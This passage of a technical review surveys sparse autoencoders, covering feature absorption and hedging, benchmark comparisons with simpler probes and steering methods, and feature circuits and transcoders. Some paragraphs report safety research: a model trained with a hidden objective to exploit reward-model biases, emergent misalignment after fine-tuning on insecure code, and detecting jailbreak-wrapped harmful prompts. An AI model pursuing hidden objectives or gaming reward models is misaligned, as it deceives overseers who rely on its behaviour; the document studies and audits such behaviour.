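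That component is only about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers ablated latent 1085, the score of the correct letter fell sharply relative to the others. When they first removed the S component from the latent, ablating the latent made little difference. The information that "short" begins with S was therefore inside the latent for "short". The researchers called this "feature absorption".

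It is easy to calculate why training favours it. Let $p$ be the direction for the parent feature, "begins with S", and $c$ the direction for the child, "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so "short" has the activation $p + c$. A dictionary can describe it with two latents, or with one latent that points halfway between them:

$$p + c = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

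| Description of "short" | Active latents (L0) | Total strength (L1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ separately | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One merged latent | 1 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ | 0 |

Both reconstructions are exact, and merging lowers the sparsity penalty whether the loss counts active latents or adds up their strengths. (The paper's proof allows the merged direction to have a length greater than 1, in which case the total strength falls to 1.) In a TopK autoencoder, merging frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

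Words such as "snake" still need a latent for $p$ alone, so the dictionary keeps one. But its encoder has to turn it off on "short", and the reading vector $p - c$ does exactly that:

$$(p - c) \cdot p = 1, \qquad (p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 0$$

The result is a latent for "begins with S, unless the word is 'short'". Its strongest examples all begin with S, so anyone reading them will label it "begins with S". Merging $p$ and $c$ does harm because the parent $p$ sometimes occurs without $c$. If they always occurred together, nothing in the data would distinguish them, and merging them would be harmless.

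Training on artificial data produced the same pattern, and a weaker form of it when the child occurred with the parent only 95 per cent of the time. In that weaker form, the parent's latent had a strength of 1 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when the child was also present.

Chanin and colleagues defined a rate of absorption based on words that the probe got right but the letter's latents missed because one other latent carried the letter information instead. They found absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the letter's latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

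Ordinary splitting is less harmful than absorption. Another dictionary had one latent for capital L and one for lower-case L, and anyone who finds both can combine them. With absorption, a researcher would have to find every exception. This is a more serious problem for a latent that is supposed to detect deception than for one that tracks spelling.

### Narrow dictionaries mix features

Absorption gets worse with width, but narrow dictionaries have a different fault. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that if there are too few latents to give each feature its own, one latent may learn a mixture of features that tend to occur together.

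Take the same parent and child, but give the autoencoder only one latent. Suppose the child is present in a fifth of the cases where the parent is. The latent could point along $p$ and ignore $c$. The direction with the lowest average error, however, is close to $0.97p + 0.23c$:

| Direction of the latent | Error on $p$ | Error on $p + c$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
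| $0.97p + 0.23c$ | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The mixture is slightly wrong every time, but its average error is smaller. When Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on data like this, its latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, which matches the calculation. They call this mixing "hedging". A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent hedging, because the mixed latent is active no more often than a pure one.

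Hedging requires only that two features be correlated, whereas absorption requires that one feature imply the other, or nearly so. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent for the first also learns a negative component of the second. If they are independent, the latent represents only the first.

The researchers tested for hedging in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing training, with an unextended copy as a control. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part, so its direction should shift along the new latent's. The old latents did shift this way, by more than would be expected with random directions. The effect was strongest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and was still present at 65,536, the largest width in this test. The researchers expect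 hedging in nearly all dictionaries for language models, since all probably have fewer latents than the model has features, and most features correlate with at least one other.

So a researcher can't avoid both faults by choosing the right width. Narrow dictionaries have more hedging, and wide ones have more absorption.

### Comparison with a dictionary made by hand

All of this might mean that language models have no neat set of features to find. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) examined a case where a model does seem to have such a set, the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They chose three attributes of each sentence: the name that is the right answer, the repeated name, and the order in which the two appear. They then used labelled examples to compute a direction for each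 value of each attribute, such as "the answer is Mary".

As few as three of these directions approximated the activations well at every location in the circuit. Replacing one direction with another edited one attribute precisely. The interactions between parts of the circuit were also sparse when described using these directions. The researchers built this dictionary as an ideal reference for judging sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder does worse on this task, the reason can't be that the model has no sparse and interpretable description.

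This doesn't make the handmade dictionary canonical. Someone could have replaced the three attributes above with three others that contain the same information: the first name, the second name and which of them is repeated. Those might fit the activations less well, but it would take an experiment to find out. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows which attributes to choose.

### Are the most active latents the least clear?

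Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose that a good dictionary, taken as a whole, is a set of "atomic interpretable units" in which latents and concepts match one to one. It should cover every concept and have no unused latents, and only a few latents should be active on any input. They don't assume that a single set is right for every purpose, because what counts as one concept depends on the level of detail someone wants.

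They argue that the usual evaluations are misleading because they give every latent equal weight. In a typical dictionary, out of thousands of latents, the ten that are most often active account for 7.8 per cent of the total strength on a token. Zhang and Wang therefore rank latents by dominance, the average over inputs of

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

In their test of labels, a judge model uses a latent's label to rank three texts on which the latent has low, medium and high activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the judge ranked the texts correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap was larger for BatchTopK (5.9 points) and TopK (5.1 points), and absent for Gated and JumpReLU. The gap persisted when the researchers compared latents that were active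 equally often.

Latents in the most dominant quarter also had more near-duplicates, with 1.64 times as many partners above a decoder cosine similarity of 0.7 as the average active latent. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, for example, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They look like separate concepts because they were active together on only 7 tokens, out of 316 for the first and 57 for the second, but adding either direction to the stream raised the score of the same word, "aim", in most of the prompts tested. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. Someone tracing what causes an output would credit whichever latent was active and miss that the two have much the same effect.

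The difference in label quality is small, and what it implies depends on how much dominance matters. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but they measure only how strongly the latents activate. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found almost no correlation between a latent's activation strength and its effect on the output. The duplicates seem more serious because they directly contradict the idea of one latent per concept.

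### What nesting repairs

Bussmann and colleagues see absorption as a fault in the training objective, and they designed the nested dictionaries of their Matryoshka autoencoders to correct it. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

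On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder designs with about 40 active latents per token. The Matryoshka version had much less absorption, and its directions were less similar to one another, which suggests fewer compounds. It was also better for detecting concepts and removing chosen ones, and it often kept this advantage as dictionaries grew, while other designs got worse. However, it explained slightly less of the variance.

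*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on artificial data, where the true features are known. Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed best but had poor latents, and the best latents came from Matryoshka autoencoders, despite their poor reconstruction. This is good evidence that reconstruction error is the wrong measure for choosing between designs.

However, the first few latents of a Matryoshka autoencoder amount to a very narrow dictionary, and hedging occurs in narrow dictionaries. *Feature Hedging* reports that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, and that changing the weight of each level in the loss improves the balance without eliminating either. Nesting also does not produce a unique dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the useful latents can differ between levels of sparsity as well as between runs.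 Zhang and Wang's dominant latents were harder to label in Matryoshka dictionaries too, by 4 points.

Differences between seeds may be easier to reduce. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used those most likely to reappear to initialise a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard autoencoder and was more stable. The method requires training several autoencoders to produce one, and it favours the latents that training finds reliably, which may not be what the language model uses.

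### Several maps of one model

The other response is to give up on canonical units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist, and advise researchers to try dictionaries of several widths and use whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing the activation space into categories, which can be divided again. On this view, different dictionaries can all be accurate, just as a road map of a country and a street plan of its capital can both be accurate.

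Feature splitting and different coverings of the same plane fit this view well, but absorption fits it badly. Absorption is like a street plan that leaves out one street for no apparent reason. The plan is wrong, and readers can't learn that the street is missing by looking at a map on another scale.

The pragmatic view also supports fewer conclusions. A researcher who finds a latent for flattery can test it by steering, whether or not another dictionary would have contained it. But they can't conclude much from finding no active latent for deception. The dictionary may lack one, the latent may be inactive in this kind of case, or a different seed might have produced one that was active. Checking a model by going through its features would require a complete and reliable list, which these experiments failed to find.

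## Are the features more useful than simpler methods?

Researchers can test a dictionary by using its latents for a task with a checkable answer, such as recognising harmful requests, and seeing whether they beat methods that need no dictionary. This test is indirect, but nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare the dictionary with. If the latents are the variables the model computes with, they should be good for detecting what it represents and changing what it does.

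This evidence about units of analysis is indirect, whether latents succeed or fail. A direction can be useful for steering even if the model never uses it in normal operation. Latents can also do worse than a rival method for reasons that have little to do with units of analysis. The rival method may have learned from labelled examples, the dictionary may be poor, or the task may depend on a concept that the model represents differently from how people define it.

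Early results on steering were encouraging. An older technique subtracted GPT-2 XL's activation on "Calm" from its activation on "Anger", then added the difference to the model's activations on other prompts to make the output angrier. Conmy and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, found a single latent for anger that produced more angry text for the same damage to the model's predictions. But when they tried to make the model talk about weddings, a handful of latents that seemed relevant worked worse than the older technique's vector.

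### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods at four places in the residual streams of two Gemma 2 models. The 500 concepts for each place came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to express the concept and half ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

The simplest method that uses these examples is the difference of means,

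$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

where $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average activation on texts with the concept and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average on texts without it. The dot product with $w$ detects the concept, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the stream steers towards it. For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers used the latent whose label had supplied the concept. In a second version, they ignored the label and picked the latent that best separated the training examples.

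They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a judge model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero.

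| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Bad labels caused much of the failure at detection, since choosing a different latent from the same dictionary raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss abstract properties. But a classifier that only counted words, with no access to Gemma's activations, scored 0.914. Good detection on these texts is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything the model uses.

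In steering, the more interesting test, the better-chosen latents did no better. Prompting won easily, but that is weak evidence about units, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference of means is a fairer baseline, since it also adds a single direction to the residual stream. It beat the latents in 58.7 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the vector that best detects it, which would explain this result. A sparse autoencoder learns separate vectors for representing and detecting each feature, so it should have had an advantage here if its latents matched the concepts.

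### Choosing latents more carefully

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought *AxBench* had underestimated latents because of the labels. They took new labels from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever the share passed a threshold. They removed rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 latents and tags that matched best.

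On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. This is a big improvement, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the existing labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches they could find. Prompting also scored higher than before, probably because tags like "baseball" are easier to write about. Selecting the latents also requires labelled data, so the method loses one of its main attractions, which is learning without labels.

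One result suggests that the latents are more than a summary of the text. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the filter for effects on the output and chose latents only because their activity matched a topic. Performance fell only modestly, and most of these latents still pushed the model towards that topic. Matching a topic doesn't guarantee this effect, as the linear probe in *AxBench* shows. The two researchers nevertheless describe steering as controlled damage to a model and see it mainly as a way to check labels.

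A simpler selection rule works for output language. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) ran a model on about 100 sentences in one language, such as Polish, and listed the latents active on all of them. Most of these responded to things like spaces and punctuation rather than to Polish. So they also ran the model on sequences of random tokens and crossed out every latent consistently active on those, which usually left fewer than five. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top two made predictions worse in the target language and hardly affected other languages. The exception was English, where removing them had almost no effect on any language.

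The researchers then steered three models to translate English sentences into twelve languages without naming the language in the prompt. The translation score below is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, a measure of translation quality. In the second task, the models read an English passage and answered questions about it in another language. Those answers were scored by their overlap with the correct answer (F1).

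| Method | Translation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the language in the prompt | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| Selected latents (LangFIR) | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Difference of means | 20.5 | 18.9 |

Prompting failed at the second task because the models mostly kept writing in English, the language of the passage. Latents beat difference of means only slightly on both averages, and on Gemma 3 4B they did worse on the second task, 20.0 to 21.7. Wong and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Daniil Gurgurov and colleagues, in which difference of means consistently beat more complex methods of language steering.

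LangFIR needs text in only one language, whereas this version of difference of means used matching sentences in several. That is a useful advantage, but it might come from LangFIR's use of random tokens rather than from the autoencoder. A difference of means between Polish text and the same random tokens would also need only one language and could show which is responsible, but it isn't among the seven baselines.

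### Probing with scarce or flawed data

A latent's strength is computed from the activation, so it can't contain information that the activation lacks. With unlimited labelled data, a good classifier trained on the activation should do at least as well as one trained on latents. Latents can help only by making the right rule easier to learn, for instance when there are few examples or some are mislabelled.

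In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers in four difficult situations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and used Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines applied logistic regression and four other standard classifiers directly to the activation.

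The researchers imagined someone with a "quiver" of methods who picks whichever does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They compared this person's test score with and without SAE probes in the quiver. They did this because trying many dictionaries and reporting the best test result would have favoured latents unfairly.

With 1,024 balanced examples, the SAE probes won on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but having them available slightly lowered the average test score. The difficult situations gave them no clear advantage either:

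- **Scarce data.** With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes to the quiver brought no average improvement at any size.
- **Imbalanced classes.** The result was the same when positive examples made up anything from 5 to 95 per cent of the data.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation labels were then unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.
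- **Shifted data.** On eight tasks they changed the test texts, for example by translating them, and logistic regression usually coped better.

In one of the shifted tasks, the classifier found a latent with the right label, but the latent was narrower than its label. It was labelled as mentions of living rooms, and it detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate at all on the French phrase.

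Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for latents. That study took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But those baselines still used only the last token, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent when the researchers added a baseline that could combine information from all tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

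The researchers admit that even the model's true features might help a probe only a little. The results are therefore strong evidence against using current dictionaries for probing, but much weaker evidence about whether the latents are the right units of analysis.

### Detecting harmful intent

In notes from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar test on one safety task. They tried to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, including when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past the model's refusals. They expected latents to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity than an ordinary probe to use accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples.

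The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, and others included an instruction that made them innocuous, such as counting the words in the request. The test set used different prompt sources, jailbreaks and innocuous instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

A linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activation, which suggests that the dictionary discards some of the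 relevant information.

The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. Smith and colleagues say their own result wouldn't have justified this on its own, but other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and the few successes were mostly on narrow or artificial tasks. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where they beat simpler methods. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the research if someone fixed its main problems.

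Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to part of this reasoning. He would expect even a perfect dictionary, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, to have little advantage in such a test. He thought the experiment tested a claim that isn't about SAEs, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something like this on three shifted tasks, using a language model to rank the latents by relevance. This improved performance on two of them, but by much less than the shift had reduced it.

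A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that harmful intent is the sort of thing people need to detect. He would have been satisfied if latents had come close to the linear probe, but he thought the gap was large enough to show that the dictionary had failed to find the right concept. The gap is a good reason to choose the probe for monitoring. It is less convincing as evidence about units of analysis, because the team itself says the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and the probe may be combining many other concepts.

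Another reader of the notes pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels learns the benchmark's concept, while a good dictionary should find the model's concept. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. This seems a better test of units, because the correct answer depends on what the model represents rather than on how people label prompts.

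### SAEBench and the trouble with proxies

Researchers who develop new autoencoders seldom run comparisons like these and mostly report reconstruction error at a given L0, because it is quick to measure. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues built SAEBench (2025) to measure more of the qualities people want from a dictionary. Its eight evaluations include loss recovered, the quality of automatic labels, absorption, and how well a few latents can classify texts. Other evaluations test whether researchers can use latents to change one attribute without disturbing related ones, or to make a model forget a subject.

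Karvonen and colleagues found that better results on the usual scores didn't reliably lead to better results on the practical tests. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders separated concepts better than designs with lower reconstruction error. This is partly because absorption improves the usual scores while making latents worse at detecting concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEBench's dictionaries to check whether newer designs were better for probing. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using 16 latents from each. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

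SAEBench's scores are only proxies. They are mainly useful for ranking autoencoders against one another, and the autoencoder that scores best on a test may still perform worse than a linear probe.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) accept most of the negative results but argue that the tests used sparse autoencoders for the wrong task. Their thesis is the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In *AxBench* and the probing studies, researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Anyone who can name a concept can collect examples of it or write a prompt about it, and a method that trains on those examples will usually beat a dictionary built in advance for no particular purpose.

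When researchers don't know what to look for, they have no examples for training a detector. A dictionary can still give them thousands of labelled candidates, and they can see which ones stand out. The dictionary's faults also matter less for this purpose. A latent that is inactive on a third of the relevant texts is a bad detector, but it may still lead researchers to the right hypothesis, which they can test by other means.

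This distinction fits the results well, but simpler methods can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but was often active on sentences labelled "grammatical", many of which were in fact ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

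The researchers later found that they could identify the same faulty labels with an ordinary logistic regression. But on the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the regression, which had learned from the faulty labels. This is an advantage of learning without labels, though they showed it on only one dataset.

**Hidden objectives.** In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes. Four teams that knew nothing about this training tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using SAEs along with other techniques such as searching the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not succeed.

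SAEs helped lead investigators to the relevant training documents. However, Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning and doesn't look inside the audited model, was a good baseline. So a simpler method would probably have found the objective, given access to the training data. An outside auditor without that data couldn't run the search, so an SAE might be more valuable to them.

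A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared the activity of latents in GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. One of the latents that became more active was for a "toxic persona" and responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering with it could produce or suppress the harmful answers, and its activity helped predict which models would give them.

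A difference of means would also have found a direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted one from a fine-tuned Qwen model and used it to suppress the harmful answers in other fine-tuned versions. But that direction comes without a description. The latent also responds to ordinary text, which gave the OpenAI group the idea that fine-tuning had strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned. The dictionary was therefore useful for suggesting a hypothesis, since the simpler method could also control the behavior.

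**Patterns in text data.** Rajiv Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to help social scientists answer questions such as what makes a headline attract readers. They trained an autoencoder on embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, then selected the latents that best predicted the outcome and had a language model describe them. Their method found more predictive patterns than a topic model and than methods in which a language model proposes hypotheses directly. It also used much less compute than the language-model methods.

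This is perhaps the clearest improvement over simpler methods, but it is the least relevant to units of analysis. The aim is to learn about headlines, so the latents can be useful whether or not any model computes with them. Similarly, finding useful groups of customers with a clustering algorithm doesn't show that customers come in natural kinds.

Marks agrees that SAEs in general resemble clustering more than a way of finding the directions a model really uses, and says he had always treated them that way. He thinks the people who should change their minds are those who hoped to make a model safe by listing everything it represents.

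Marks thinks most of the value lies outside discovery. He is more interested in cases where researchers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues had a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions from short biographies, but gender and profession always went together in its training data. They read the labels of the latents it relied on and switched off those about gender, without needing any examples where they didn't go together. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that this task had been too easy, but that the argument still holds for concepts that don't show up in particular words. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, because anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could usually put it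 into collecting better data.

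## Can the features explain how a model computes?

Researchers can detect a concept or steer with it using only a direction, but to explain a computation they also need to know what produces that direction and what responds to it. A dictionary for the residual stream doesn't show either by itself, so researchers have looked for ways to connect latents into circuits.

### Connections in the weights

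Researchers can calculate some of a latent's connections from a model's weights, without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026) did this for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They multiplied each latent's reading vector and direction by matrices from the language model, including the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. A head's query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and its key matrix turns each earlier token's vector into a key. The dot product of the query and a key determines how strongly the head attends to that earlier token.

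| Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Reading vector times embedding | Which input tokens activate the latent |
| Direction times unembedding | Which output tokens the latent promotes |
| Direction times query matrix | How the latent changes what its own token attends to |
| Direction times key matrix | How the latent changes the attention its token gets from later ones |

The researchers looked for latents whose ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, with the scores concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the Gemma latents met these criteria for output tokens, but each cut-off was the median of one reference layer, so the share means little. The change with depth is more informative. In Llama, almost no early latents promote a coherent set of tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. Coherent sets of input tokens are common in the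 earliest layers and almost absent after the first third of the model.

Other latents direct attention. Liu and Deng calculated how each head would divide its attention if every token's vector consisted of a single latent. Every layer had some latents that put more than 95 per cent of a head's attention on ten other latents. Real vectors contain many latents, so they also ablated these latents on real text. This changed the head's attention far more than ablating a comparable latent did, with a median ratio of at least 43 in every test. A label based on the texts that activate such a latent would probably miss this role, as in Smith's example of a counter.

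These calculations cover only one step, from a latent to the next attention layer or directly to the output. They can't follow a latent through an MLP, because its effect there has no fixed strength and depends on what else is in the stream. Suppose a latent adds 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If everything else adds 2, the neuron's output rises from 2 to 3, but if everything else adds −3, the output is 0 with or without the latent.

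### Circuits for particular prompts

One way round this is to measure the connections on particular prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They then rewrote each activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + e$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error. Because they kept the error in the sum, the model's output stayed the same, but they could now change one latent at a time and see what happened. Wang and colleagues had worked with whole attention heads in the same way.

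For a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured $m$, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a latent is the change in $m$ when its strength on the first prompt takes the value it has on the second. Like Templeton and colleagues, they estimated these effects from a gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (f_{\text{second}} - f_{\text{first}}) \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}$$

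If a latent for plural subjects goes from 0 to 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is 1.5. The estimate can be wrong if the gradient changes between the two values. Suppose $m$ contains the term $\text{ReLU}(f - 1)$. Moving $f$ from 0 to 3 raises this term by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. The group therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. In this example, seven of the ten points have a gradient of 1, so the estimate becomes $3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$.

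The circuit consists of the nodes and connections whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. Errors can also be nodes, with each error vector treated as a single node.

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and calculated faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survived:

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

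On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because a single error node can carry a great deal of information, and performance suffered badly when the researchers removed the error nodes in the residual stream. The "neurons" also included coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention outputs. There is no special reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful, and outperforming the MLPs' hidden units would be harder.

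A circuit small enough for people to read may explain much less of the model's behavior. For the choice between "does" and "do" after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", the group raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and could then make out two routes. In one, latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, latents that detect the end of the clause help bring the same information to the verb's position. But this smaller circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

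The group also used an algorithm to cluster passages by the computation behind the next token, and extracted circuits for thousands of clusters. Some circuits showed separate mechanisms behind what had looked like one behaviour. In Pythia-70M, for example, one latent promoted "to" as the next token after words that can take an infinitive, and another promoted it after the object of a verb or preposition.

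Marks and colleagues' practical test, SHIFT, used the profession classifier that had learned to rely on gender because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. They found a circuit of 67 latents, examined what activated each one, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. The table gives accuracy in per cent on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 on gender.

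| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group's profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The neurons did worse even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose neurons but not latents. They had wanted to choose the neurons by interpreting them, as they did with the latents, but could make sense of almost none. Marks later thought the task was too easy, but the experiment shows that people can use a circuit of latents to predict and change what a classifier depends on.

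### Transcoders

The connections in a sparse feature circuit hold for the prompts used to find them. On another prompt, different neurons are active, and a path through an MLP may be stronger or missing. Placing autoencoders on either side of the MLP doesn't remove this dependence on the prompt, because the model's own neurons still lie between them.

A transcoder replaces those neurons. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output through a wide layer of sparse latents:

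$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each latent reads from the stream with a vector $r$ and writes to it with a direction $d$. The direct connection from latent $i$ to latent $j$ of a later transcoder is

$$w_{ij} = r_j \cdot d_i$$

and, apart from the rescaling by layer normalization, this number is the same on every input. If $w_{ij}$ is 0.5 and latent $i$ has strength 4, it adds 2 to latent $j$'s input, whatever else is active. The nonlinearity now sits inside the latents, so researchers no longer have to trace a path through thousands of neurons.

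*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. On Pythia-160M, labels for transcoder latents scored 85.4 per cent on fuzzing, compared with 74.6 per cent for autoencoder latents. But putting the transcoder into the model raised the loss by 1.23 per cent, slightly more than the 1.10 per cent for the autoencoder.

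They suggest that one reason for the transcoder's error is that, with 32 latents active, its output can respond to at most 32 directions in the input at a time, while an MLP responds to many more. They therefore added a "skip" matrix, which maps the input directly to the output alongside the latents. The table compares these skip transcoders with autoencoders, each with 32 active latents.

| Model | Fuzzing, autoencoder | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Loss increase, autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
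|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
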